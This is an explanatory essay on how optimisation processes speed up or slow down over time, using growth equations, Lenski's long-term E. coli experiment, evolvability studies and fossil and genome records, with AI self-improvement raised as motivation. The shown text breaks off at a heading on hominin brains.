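# Why natural selection, economies and AI may speed up differently over time

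## Constant, accelerating and output-dependent growth

An optimisation process searches through many possible designs and keeps those that do better by some standard. In natural selection, the oldest example on Earth, mutation supplies variants of an organism, and the variants that leave more offspring spread. In human economies, farmers, firms and laboratories try new techniques and copy the profitable ones. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test architectures, training methods and data, and build the next system from what worked. In all three processes, each round starts from the results of the last, so improvements accumulate.

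The pace of accumulation has varied widely. Some searches slow down as they go on. Output per person in the United States has grown at much the same rate for two centuries, while the world economy, over the very long run, has grown faster as it became larger. The comparison between natural selection, economies and AI has drawn attention because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. People who expect runaway acceleration and people who doubt it both cite the biological and economic record, which is hard to interpret without specifying what is growing and what "faster" means.

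### Pressure and output

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes an optimisation process as something that hits small targets in a large search space. A random arrangement of a car's parts would almost certainly not drive, so the process that produced a working car must have done some optimising. Yudkowsky concedes that the description is an approximation, since neither evolution nor human beings pursue a consistent goal.

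In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post of October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization in bits. His method ranks all possible outcomes by the standard in question, finds the share that are at least as good as the one the process reached, and takes the base-two logarithm of one over that share. A one-in-a-million design scores 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that nobody has defined a random try. Shuffling a car's finished parts is unlikely to produce a working car, and shuffling its atoms is vastly less likely to, so the same car gets two very different scores. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses several proposed measures. Biologists and economists have mostly used none of them, and instead measure something easier to observe, such as reproductive success, population or the value of goods produced.

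Bits of this kind measure how good the result is, but not how much search effort went into it. Optimisation pressure is the search effort applied per unit of time, such as researcher-hours per year or the number of organisms exposed to selection in each generation. Output, written A from here on, is the accumulated result on some stated scale.

Output can speed up or slow down while the pressure stays constant. Suppose a firm applies constant pressure by keeping fifty engineers on one product for twenty years. Output may grow faster and faster if each tool they build makes the next one easier to build, but growth will become very slow if they find the easy improvements first. A graph of output against time looks the same whether the fifty engineers got better tools or the firm hired five hundred more. Yudkowsky separates pressure from output for this reason, to argue that a self-improving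 AI would break with all earlier history.

### The growth equation

The growth rate of A is its proportional change per unit of time: 3% a year, say, whatever the size of A. A compact way to let that rate depend on the level already reached is

growth rate = s × A^B

where s is a constant that sets the overall speed and B is the scale effect. The name and the letter come from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which applies the equation to the history of the world economy. With B at zero, A^B equals 1 and the level of output makes no difference. With B at 1, doubling the output doubles the growth rate. With B at −1, doubling the output halves it.

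To get from a growth rate to a path over time, multiply both sides by A. The amount added per unit of time is then s × A^(1+B), and the solution, for any B other than zero and a starting level A₀, is

A(t) = (A₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

If B is negative, the bracket and A both grow forever, but A's proportional growth rate falls. If B is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = A₀^(−B) / (s·B), when A becomes infinite. If B is zero, a separate formula is needed, and A grows exponentially as A₀·e^(st).

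Starting from A = 1 with s at 3% a year, the main cases come out like this:

| B | Path of A | Time each doubling takes, relative to the one before | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 + 0.03t (linear) | 2 times | none |
| −1/2 | (1 + 0.015t)² (quadratic) | 1.41 times | none |
| 0 | e^(0.03t) (exponential) | the same | none |
| 1/2 | 1 / (1 − 0.015t)² (hyperbolic) | 0.71 times | year 66.7 |
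| 1 | 1 / (1 − 0.03t) (hyperbolic) | 0.5 times | year 33.3 |

The third column shows why A reaches infinity in a finite time. At B = 1, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the next 4.2, and the endless series of doublings adds up to 33.3 years. A hyperbola may still describe part of a real process, just as an exponential describes the early growth of a bacterial colony well even though it has no ceiling. If A is a physical quantity, the hyperbola must stop describing it before the date of infinity.

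Notation varies between sources, which causes confusion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts the exponent on the amount added instead of on the growth rate and calls it r, so his r is 1 + B and his exponential case is r = 1. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) does the same with the letter γ. The meaning of "hyperbolic" also varies. Roodman complained, in a comment on the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that it used the word mostly for B = 1 but in places for any B above zero. The difference matters because evidence against B = 1 does not rule out B = 1/2, which also reaches infinity in finite time. The wider sense is more useful.

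Growth is exponential only when B is exactly zero. It is slower when B is negative and explosive when B is positive, which is why economists call exponential growth a knife-edge. Exponential growth is also the only case in which the parts of a system need not interact. Roodman takes this argument from a 1960 paper on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. Suppose two islands each have an output of 1 and grow at 3% a year. Counted as one country, they have an output of 2, which also grows at 3%. If B were 1, the combined country would grow at 6%, which could happen only if something passed between the islands, such as inventions that one copied from the other. A negative B for the combined country would require the islands to get in each other's way, perhaps by fishing the same waters. Any claim that B differs from zero therefore implies that the parts of the system interact,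 which raises the question of how they do so.

The scale effect combines two influences. Past output can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it can change how much effort goes into looking. If improvements get harder to find as they accumulate, the growth rate might equal the pressure divided by the square root of A. With fixed pressure, B is −1/2 and the growth rate keeps falling. But if pressure rises in proportion to output, as it would if larger harvests fed more inventors, the growth rate becomes proportional to A divided by its square root, which is the square root of A. B is then +1/2, and A reaches infinity in a finite time even though improvements are as hard to find as before. Ord makes the same substitution in a fuller model, introduced by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, that also accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

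### What it is that accelerates

People often call exponential growth "accelerating", which is right in the sense that output rises by more each year, but the growth rate stays constant. At 3% a year, an output of 1 gains 0.030 in the first year and 0.073 in the thirtieth, while every doubling takes the same 23 years. The curve gets steeper on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards is a multiplication by the same factor.

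In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the same research, Roodman warns early on against mistaking "the bigger, the faster" for exponential growth. His example of exponential growth is a virus whose carriers double every week. There are far more new cases in the tenth week than in the first, but the growth rate is 100% a week in both. He makes a stronger claim about the world economy, that its doublings have come faster over time.

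The quadratic row in the table shows how misleading the loose usage can be. With B at −1/2, the yearly additions keep rising while the growth rate keeps falling, from 3% at the start to about 2.1% in year 30. From these figures, one writer could truthfully report that progress was speeding up and another that it was slowing down. The stricter usage reserves "accelerating growth" for a growth rate that itself rises. This definition doesn't specify why the rate rises, and output-dependent growth, where the rate follows the level of output, is only one possible cause.

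### Three paths from the same start

The table compares three versions of an output, A, that starts at 1 and initially grows at 3% a year. In the first, the growth rate stays constant. In the second, it rises by 0.15 percentage points every year for reasons unrelated to A, such as a government raising the research budget on a fixed schedule. In the third, the rate is 3% times A, so growth comes entirely from feedback from A. The table gives the level of A in each year, with the growth rate at that moment in brackets. All rates compound continuously.

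| Year | Constant rate | Rate rises for outside reasons | Rate proportional to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| 10 | 1.35 (3%) | 1.45 (4.5%) | 1.43 (4.3%) |
| 20 | 1.82 (3%) | 2.46 (6%) | 2.50 (7.5%) |
| 25 | 2.12 (3%) | 3.38 (6.75%) | 4.00 (12%) |
| 30 | 2.46 (3%) | 4.83 (7.5%) | 10.0 (30%) |
| 33 | 2.69 (3%) | 6.09 (7.95%) | 100 (300%) |

The constant rate drops behind early. The two accelerating paths, however, stay within about 2.3% of each other for the whole of the first twenty years, and they cross shortly before year 19. Few historical series are accurate to 2%. An observer in year 20 would have good evidence that growth had sped up and next to none about why, although one path reaches infinity thirteen years later and the other never does. (The second path follows e^(0.03t + 0.00075t²), which accelerates indefinitely and is finite at every date.)

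To test for B = 1, *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) recommends plotting 1/A against time, because this kind of hyperbola then becomes a falling straight line. It recommends this only with good data over a sufficiently large range, and the example shows why. In years 10, 20 and 30, 1/A is 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10 on the feedback path, which is a perfectly straight line. On the outside-driven path it is 0.69, 0.41 and 0.21, which differs clearly from the feedback path only in year 30.

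Real data can make constant and accelerating growth even harder to tell apart. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) fits carbon dioxide figures for 1959 to 2009 about equally well with an exponential and with a curve that reaches infinity in 2132, and calls the two fits "almost undistinguishable". The two types of curve also fit the figures for 1850 to 1954 about equally well, though the accelerating one then reaches infinity in 2304. Over the full span from 1850, the accelerating curve's squared error is 12% smaller, which is some evidence for it but hardly decisive. These comparisons only test whether the growth rate was constant or rising, not what caused any rise.

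More data would not fully solve the problem. In the feedback column, the growth rate at time t equals 0.03 / (1 − 0.03t). A schedule that set the growth rate by this formula in advance, with no feedback, would reproduce the column exactly. Some such schedule exists for any smooth path of A. It may be contrived, and a reasonable person may discount it for that reason, but we cannot rule it out from the values of A alone.

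The two kinds of growth respond differently to a disturbance. Suppose a disaster destroys half the output in year 20. If feedback drives growth, the rate immediately falls from 7.5% to 3.75%, but if growth follows an outside schedule, the rate is still 6% just after the disaster.

### Costs, production and a war

Since Theodore Wright's work on aeroplanes in 1936, economists who study manufacturing costs have observed that the unit cost of many products falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. One explanation is that people learn to make things more cheaply by making them, so the fall in costs depends on output. The rival account is a time trend in which costs fall by a constant percentage every year, like the price of computing under Moore's law.

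In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested the two laws on 51 products and technologies. They made forecasts from successive points in the past, using a few years of data each time, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. The two laws tended to perform alike because cumulative production grew at a nearly constant rate for most of the products. When the rate is constant, the laws are observationally equivalent, in the paper's term. For example, if cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every five years, then cost also falls by 20% every five years, and no statistical method can tell whether production or time caused the fall. Causation can also run the other way, because cheaper goods sell more, which raises production.

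Separating the effect of accumulated production on costs from that of time requires production that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses data on American arms manufacture during the Second World War, when military needs set demand. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling during the cut. Using 152 monthly series on labour productivity and cost data on more than 500 military products, the paper estimates that accumulated production and time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

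That result is good but limited. The strength of the effect varied widely between products, and the data could not show whether workers had learned by doing or research had simply expanded along with production. Even this evidence was available only because of a world war. Most of the growth records that people cite in arguments about AI come from a single history, with no comparable experiment.

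### The regime depends on the scale

So far we have treated A as if its units were obvious. It is clear what it means for a population to double, but skill and intelligence have no natural unit, so changing the scale used to measure them can move a process from one row of the table to another.

Ord uses chess engines as an example. Programmers usually rate them in Elo points, and on that scale they have improved at a roughly steady pace, which has led some writers to say that chess AI is improving only linearly. An Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Under the usual convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If an engine gains 40 points a year, its Elo growth is linear, with B at −1, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by about 26% a year, which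 is exponential growth, with B at zero. A third scale is the share of points the engine would win from an opponent that was its equal at the start. That share rises from 50% to 91% after ten years and 99% after twenty, by which time progress on this scale has almost stopped. The engine is the same on all three scales, and Ord doubts whether there is a fact of the matter about which one is right.

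Raising A to any positive power is a less disruptive change of scale, because it can change the size of B but not its sign. If the new measure is the square of the old, for example, a B of 1 becomes 1/2, and exponential growth stays exponential. Taking logarithms, however, turns one regime into another. Yudkowsky's bits are also logarithms, so a search whose results become twice as improbable every year gains only one bit a year.

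Ord notes that whether a path reaches infinity depends less on the choice of measure than whether it outpaces an exponential, since if A grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. The exception is a measure with an upper limit. For example, engineers rate machines by the mean time between failures, which can go to infinity simply because a machine stops failing. On a scale of reliability, the same machine has only reached 100%.

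We can therefore conclude very little from an upward-bending curve alone. For each case, from bacteria in flasks to AI systems that do AI research, we need to know what was measured and on which scale. We also need to know what the search used while that measure rose, whether organisms, people, money or computing power, because a steady gain means something different if the effort behind it grew twentyfold. Finally, we need to know whether the output went back into the search as input or the extra effort came from somewhere else.

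## Bacteria evolving in the laboratory since 1988

On 24 February 1988 Richard Lenski, a biologist then at the University of California, Irvine, started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks of weak glucose solution. All twelve descended from one ancestral strain, and they are still evolving. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski describes a design meant to explore open-ended questions about how evolution proceeds and whether it repeats itself. The experiment is also close to a search under constant pressure, because the flasks, food and daily routine stay the same. If improvement speeds up or slows down, the cause is therefore probably inside the bacteria.

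### Twelve flasks and a freezer

Each day a researcher moves 0.1 ml of every culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, and then run out of glucose. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population at −80°C. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

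In a competition, researchers mix the descendants and their ancestor in one flask, count the cells of each, let them grow through one or more daily cycles and count again. They tell the two strains apart by a harmless genetic marker that makes one form red colonies and the other white on a special plate. Relative fitness, w, is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's. If the descendants double 1.7 times while the ancestor doubles once, w is 1.7.

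This number is easy to misread because a strain that wins in a shared flask need not grow better by itself, as *The stagnation paradox* (2021) points out. The paper notes that Wikipedia said the populations grew about 70% faster than their ancestor by generation 20,000, when the cited source reported that the evolved populations yield fewer cells when grown separately. (The cells are larger.) Fitter bacteria don't get more glucose or produce a bigger population, so there is almost no feedback from higher fitness to the number of mutants that selection can test.

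One population did find such a route. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* reports that after about 31,000 generations, a lineage began to eat citrate, which the medium contains only to help the cells take up iron. This gave the lineage a second food supply. The usual competition test no longer works on this population, so the fitness figures below exclude it from that point.

### Growth that slows without stopping

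Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013), fitted two curves to the average fitness of the populations over 50,000 generations. One has a ceiling and the other, a power law, does not. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted versions, with t in generations:

ceiling curve: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

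power law: w = (bt + 1)^a, with b = 0.00515 and a = 0.0950

Biologists in this field call the ceiling curve "hyperbolic" because its graph is part of a hyperbola that flattens out. Hyperbolic growth in the growth equation goes to infinity, whereas the ceiling curve never exceeds a fitness of 1.70.

The table gives the values from the two formulas. The last column is the growth rate under the power law at that moment.

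| Generation | Ceiling curve | Power law | Growth rate per 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.8% |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 0.47% |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 0.19% |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 | 0.01% |

For the first 20,000 generations the curves are hard to tell apart. Both fit the full record well, though the power law fits it much better. As a harder test, Wiser and his co-authors fitted each curve to an early part of the data, such as the first 20,000 generations, and compared its forecast with what happened later. The ceiling curve consistently forecast too little improvement, while the power law was accurate.

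The scale effect B follows from the power law in two steps. The slope of w divided by w itself is the growth rate, which comes to ab / (bt + 1). Since bt + 1 equals w^(1/a), we can replace time with fitness:

growth rate = ab × w^(−1/a)

This is the growth equation with s = ab and B = −1/a. The fitted exponent gives B ≈ −10.5, so a 10% rise in fitness cuts its growth rate by 63%. At B = −1, a 10% rise in output lowers the growth rate by only 9%. The first doubling of fitness should take about 286,000 generations, or 120 years of daily transfers, and the second nearly 1,500 times as long. Fitness never stops growing, however, and it has no ceiling. The forecasts still remain plausible. Lenski and colleagues note that even millions of generations ahead, the predicted fitness implies that the population would multiply at rates some bacteria already achieve in ideal conditions.

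The slowdown appears whether or not fitness is measured on a logarithmic scale, though its size depends on the scale. The measure w compares numbers of doublings, which are logarithms. To undo the logarithm, we can calculate how many times as many descendants the evolved strain would leave as its ancestor while the ancestor multiplied a hundredfold. The answer is 100^(w−1), which is about 5 at generation 5,000 and 25 at generation 50,000. This measure's growth rate falls about 150-fold over the 50,000 generations, compared with about 260-fold for w.

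### The forecast for generation 60,000

Lenski and colleagues tested the two curves on data that had not been used to fit either one. They expected very small gains, so they ran more than 1,100 competitions, using nine of the populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The other three populations no longer suited the test. They used an evolved strain from generation 40,000 as the common opponent instead of the ancestor, because closely matched competitors can share a flask for longer and give more precise results.

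Fitness rose in all nine populations. The average gain over the 20,000 generations was 5.1%, while the power law predicted 3.9% and the ceiling curve predicted 1.3%. The ceiling curve clearly fails. The power law's prediction was much closer but still too low, by a margin that is just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

The predicted slowdown did not occur either. The populations gained 2.4% in the first 10,000 generations and 2.7% in the second, while the power law predicted 2.1% and 1.7%. With nine populations, this difference could easily be noise. Still, fitting the power law's exponent to these 20,000 generations alone gives about 0.12 instead of 0.095, and a B of about −8. We should therefore be fairly confident that B is strongly negative, but much less confident about its exact value.

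*Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at generation 82,000, after three years in Texas, and that the laboratory had frozen generation 82,500 by late November. In 2024 Alexa Morton, who managed the laboratory in Texas, noticed that a population with white colonies had begun to produce red ones. She found one red colony among about a hundred white at generation 80,000, roughly equal numbers at 80,500 and only red at 80,767. Sequencing ruled out contamination at generation 80,500. A mutation had reversed the colour marker. The marker doesn't affect fitness, so the reversal must have spread alongside another mutation that does. This shows that useful mutations still appear after 80,000 generations, though colony colours don't measure how much these mutations add to fitness.

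### Why improvement slows

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) describes the early history as a series of steps. Large beneficial mutations swept through the populations one after another for about 2,000 generations, and then progress slowed. Wiser and his co-authors explain the slowdown with a model that has two main components.

Diminishing-returns epistasis means that a beneficial mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fitter. Clonal interference is competition between lineages that carry different beneficial mutations. These bacteria reproduce without sex, so two beneficial mutations in different cells can't end up in the same genome. One lineage has to drive out the other, and the losing lineage's mutation disappears. Clonal interference affects how fast the populations gain fitness at any given fitness level, while diminishing returns make those gains slow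 down as fitness rises.

*Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (2018) helps to show how much of the slowdown needs a biological explanation. If successful mutations arrived at a steady rate and each added the same amount of fitness, fitness would rise in a straight line, which means B = −1. But fitter bacteria use up the day's glucose sooner, which leaves selection less time to act each day. With this effect included, fitness grows as the square root of time, and B is −2. The measured curve bends far more sharply. The paper's power-law fit has an exponent of about 0.096, or a B of −10.4, so diminishing returns among mutations must account for most of the slowdown.

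Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, showed that the shape of the fitness curve is weak evidence about its cause. Suppose a bacterium has a fixed number of genes that it would do better without. Each time it loses one, fewer remain to lose, so adaptation slows even though no mutation changes the benefit of another. With suitably chosen parameters, this explanation and several others can fit the fitness data about as well as diminishing returns do.

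Good and Desai also counted mutations, using six populations with ordinary mutation rates. On their slightly different measure of fitness, nearly two-thirds of the gain came in the first 5,000 generations. The mutations accumulated much more evenly, about half of them after generation 10,000. By generation 40,000 a typical cell carried about 60, of which fewer than 30 should have been neutral passengers, so most were probably beneficial. Many existing models cannot produce so many beneficial mutations with so little late improvement in fitness. The data were consistent with two phases, an early burst with strong diminishing returns and then a long period in which beneficial mutations kept arriving with the same range of effects.

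If the second phase is real, improvement should have stopped slowing at some point. The steady gains between generations 40,000 and 60,000 are consistent with that, but also with the power law. Population Ara+1 doesn't fit simple diminishing returns. It was the least fit of the nine at generation 40,000, so it should have had the most room to improve, but it gained only 2.5% over the next 20,000 generations, the least of any. Lenski and colleagues think it is stuck in a region of genetic possibilities with few good options nearby.

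Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found that different ways of calculating fitness can rank the same mutants differently and can affect whether mutations appear to interact. The measure in Lenski's experiment divides by the ancestor's growth in the shared flask, and that growth can depend on the competitor. This is a reason to be careful with exact exponents, but the choice of measure seems unlikely to explain a slowdown this large.

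### A hundred times more mutations

The search has more resources when there are more cells or when each cell mutates more often, because both increase the supply of beneficial mutations. In a small population, these mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next appears, so doubling the population roughly doubles the speed of adaptation. In a large population, many beneficial mutations spread at once.

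A rough calculation shows why beneficial mutations compete with each other. Good and Desai put the population size at about 30 million in their models. A new mutant with a 10% advantage, which is about the largest a mutation gives, multiplies by a factor of 1.6 a day relative to the other cells. Starting as one cell in 30 million, it needs about 250 generations to make up half the population. Other beneficial mutations appear long before then, and most of them will be outcompeted.

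Extra mutations mainly add contestants to this race. Suppose that only the best of the contestants wins and that their advantages follow an exponential distribution, with many small ones and a few large. The best of ten will then have, on average, 2.9 times the typical advantage. The best of a hundred will have 5.2 times and the best of a thousand 7.5 times. Each tenfold increase in the number of contestants adds the same fixed amount to the winner's advantage, so the speed of adaptation rises far less than the supply of mutations. (Human research may have a similar problem when several teams chase the same discovery.)

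Several populations lost part of their DNA repair machinery, which raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. Lenski and colleagues tested nine populations, including three of these hypermutators, and all three were fitter than any of the other six at each date. The probability of this happening by chance at any single date is about 1%.

The extra mutations helped, but not by much. The standard deviation of fitness across all nine populations was only about 5%, whereas the power law would put the hypermutators about 55% ahead of the rest if they had evolved a hundred times faster. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hypermutators gained 5.9% on average and the others 4.7%. A hundredfold increase in the mutation rate thus accompanied gains about a quarter larger, and even that difference is uncertain because there were only three hypermutators, whose gains ranged from 4.7% to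 7.6%. Hypermutators are also held back because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

It is hard to isolate the effect of population size in an experiment. The obvious method, changing the daily dilution, also changes the number of generations and the kind of selection the bacteria face, according to an abstract in the publication list of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment.

### Selection for a better search

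Hypermutators show that selection can alter the search process itself. A lineage with faulty DNA repair is more likely to produce the next beneficial mutation, and the fault spreads along with that mutation. Faulty repair increases mutations of every kind, but selection might also make useful mutations in particular more likely. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation evolvability. Akst, in *Evolvability, observed*, reported on an earlier study in which the most successful strains in Lenski's experiment were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. Even so, Wagner (2022) wrote that after decades of speculation there was little experimental evidence that selection had favoured evolvability for its own sake.

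Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), set out to produce such evidence. They worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can either make cellulose and form a mat on the surface of the liquid or live without making it. A mutation can switch it from one form to the other. The researchers required each lineage to switch back and forth repeatedly, each time within a fixed number of days. They started each round from a single colony, so every switch needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed, it went extinct and a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaced it. A lineage could thus "reproduce" by being good at mutating into the required form.

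The three-year selection experiment used four groups of eight lineages. One group died out. In two others, the winning lineages were ordinary hypermutators, with mutation rates across the genome 300 and 350 times higher than normal. After 80 rounds, the fourth group had evolved a more specific adaptation.

Its lineages at first switched through mutations in many different genes, but more and more of the switches came to involve a single regulatory gene. Several early mutations made the cells read this gene more actively, which also made copying errors in it about three times as common. Eventually one such error duplicated a stretch of seven DNA letters. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so the extra seven garbled the rest of the gene and turned it off. Losing the extra copy turned the gene on again. Repeated sequences are also easy to miscopy, so the first extra copy raised the local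 error rate another 150-fold. With five extra copies, the local rate was more than 10,000 times that of the original strain, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome was normal. Switches of this kind were associated with a fall in extinctions from 26% to 10% per round.

The mechanism could accelerate itself, because each added copy made it easier to add more. That didn't happen in the main experiment, where every lineage that gained several copies later went back to one. Barnett and colleagues suspect that the flasks already held enough cells to supply the right mutant without an extreme error rate. To check, they made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only one day per switch. Survival now depended on a higher error rate, and after ten rounds the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, with as many as 16 in some.

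This is good evidence that natural selection can improve its own search, but the improvement is mostly confined to switching between two forms that the lineage had already produced dozens of times. There was some benefit beyond this switching. In the switch away from cellulose, 21% of the changes that used the repeated sequence came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of other changes, and some of those mutations raised fitness. This is probably because lineages that switched early had time left to adapt in other ways.

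How often this happens in nature is uncertain. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" because they strictly enforced the extinction and replacement of lineages, and they expect such stringent conditions to be rare. Their best natural example is disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing their surface to escape the immune system and whose genomes contain many error-prone sequences of the same type. These bacteria face a recurring challenge, but a record of past solutions is much less useful when the next problem is unlike any earlier one. Even so, the researchers suggest that several such switches in one genome could combine to produce new forms.

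## The fossil record, genomes and brains

Lenski's experiment covers less than forty years, one species and one unchanging environment. Outside the laboratory, natural selection has been at work for more than three billion years. Researchers can't use relative fitness to tell whether it sped up over that time, because they can't make extinct species compete with living ones. They instead measure things that leave a trace, such as the number of kinds of animal in the sea, the amount of working DNA in a genome and the size of the brain. Whether natural selection appears to have sped up depends heavily on which of these they choose.

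### Kinds of animal in the sea

Shells fossilise well, so marine animals have one of the best long fossil records, detailed from the start of the Cambrian period 541 million years ago. Species counts are too patchy to use worldwide, so palaeontologists count genera or families instead. They have fitted several curves to these counts, and the curves differ in how diversity affects its own growth rate.

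| Curve | Growth rate as diversity rises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | falls to zero at a ceiling | species compete for a limited number of places |
| Exponential | stays the same (B = 0) | each species gives rise to others at a steady rate, with no ceiling in reach |
| Hyperbolic | rises (B above zero) | diversity itself makes further diversity easier |

The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski championed the logistic curve. In *How did life become so diverse?*, Michael Benton and Brent Emerson trace it to a theory about islands, which can hold only so many species. Sepkoski treated the oceans as one big island, where new species evolve instead of arriving by sea. *Dynamics of Origination and Extinction in the Marine Fossil Record* notes that a curve with a single ceiling failed. Sepkoski moved to three linked curves, one for each of the great groups of animals that dominated the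 seas in turn. Benton and Emerson object that with enough ceilings the pattern is really continual expansion. The most recent group has also spread dramatically for 100 million years without levelling off.

Benton instead proposes exponential growth with occasional setbacks from mass extinctions. He and Emerson also suggest that more species create more opportunities for other species to form. Taken literally, that would make the growth rate rise with diversity, but they think new forms are increasingly refinements of old ones, and they expect the worldwide total to follow a damped exponential, whose growth rate falls.

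Markov and Korotayev (2007) report in *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend* that changes in marine diversity correlate much better with a hyperbola than with either of the other curves. In *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, Korotayev, Markov and Grinin propose a feedback to explain this, in which more kinds of animal make communities more complex, and more complex communities support still more kinds. Another possible explanation is that something outside the system, such as a changing climate, kept raising the growth rate, which would also make growth outpace an exponential.

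A hyperbola is steepest near its end, however, where the counts are most suspect. Geological processes destroy or bury old rocks, so younger rocks yield more fossils. Including living animals adds another bias, which palaeontologists call the pull of the Recent. If a genus is alive today and has left a single fossil from 30 million years ago, it counts as present throughout the time in between. An extinct genus counts only from its first known fossil to its last.

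Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, tried to remove such biases by standardising the sampling, which roughly means comparing equally large samples of fossils from every period. Their data set represents 3.5 million specimens. The steep rise of the last 100 million years or so appeared only under the older methods. With standardised sampling, diversity rose modestly, showed no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, and was less than twice as high in the Neogene, which began 23 million years ago, as in the middle of the Palaeozoic, nearly 400 million years earlier. By contrast, *The tectonic cause of mass extinctions and the genomic contribution to biodiversification* (2012) fits a straight line to the logarithm of Sepkoski's genus counts and gives growth of 0.39% per million years, which would have more than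 quadrupled diversity over the same time.

Benton and Emerson had defended the record a year earlier. They cited work in which the pull of the Recent was trivial for bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels, and argued that counts of families and genera are coarse enough to be little affected by much of the bias. That may be true of the broad outline, including the mass extinctions, but the case for a hyperbola depends on the shape of the late rise. Life on land might be different. *Possible Origin of Stagnation and Variability of Earth's Biodiversity* (2014) describes exponential growth on the continents as commonly accepted and the marine pattern as disputed. But the curves on land also vary by group. Benton and Emerson describe the land vertebrate curve as exponential and the insect curve as close to a straight line, which means a falling growth rate.

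None of these curves measures how good the animals are. A count of genera is closer to the number of separate lineages in which selection is at work, so it reflects the size of the search as much as its results.

### Working DNA

The length of functional DNA in a genome comes closer to measuring accumulated design. Total genome length would be a poor guide, since some lungfish have genomes more than ten times as long as ours. In *Life Before Earth* (2013), the biologists Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon counted only functional, non-redundant DNA, which leaves out repeats and stretches with no known use, and plotted its length against the date when each type of organism appeared. *Chemical Elements Abundance in the Universe and the Origin of Life* (2016) lists the five groups behind the fitted line: prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria), eukaryotes (whose cells have a nucleus),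 worms, fish and mammals.

The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the growth looks exponential. Sharov and Gordon extended the line back to a single base pair, one "letter" of DNA, and reached a date of 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Because the Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, they concluded that life began elsewhere and travelled here.

The same line can instead support the conclusion that the search was fastest before the first data point. If a tenth of the three billion base pairs in a human genome are useful, growing to that size from one base pair took about 28 doublings, or one every 345 million years on Sharov and Gordon's dates. The line puts the first 18 doublings before the earliest known cells, about 3.5 billion years ago. If life began on Earth, those 18 took at most a billion years, or 55 million years each, and growth then slowed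 about sixfold.

*Life After Earth* (2013) disputes the extrapolation on several grounds. There are very few data for the first two billion years of the Earth's history, and genomes may have grown at very different rates then. The functional genome sizes of extinct organisms are guesses based on living organisms, whose own functional genome sizes are uncertain. Errors in the dates also make the estimated age too high, because they tend to flatten the fitted line, which then reaches one base pair at an earlier date. The estimate changes by billions of years with the measure of complexity. Sharov and Gordon mention another measure that puts the origin of life 5 to 6 billion years ago.

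The five groups trace a route to mammals, but bacteria have been evolving for just as long and still have small genomes. The line therefore shows how the most complex genomes grew rather than how fast selection was improving organisms in general. Five points are also too few to tell a constant rate from one that changed gradually.

### Hominin brains

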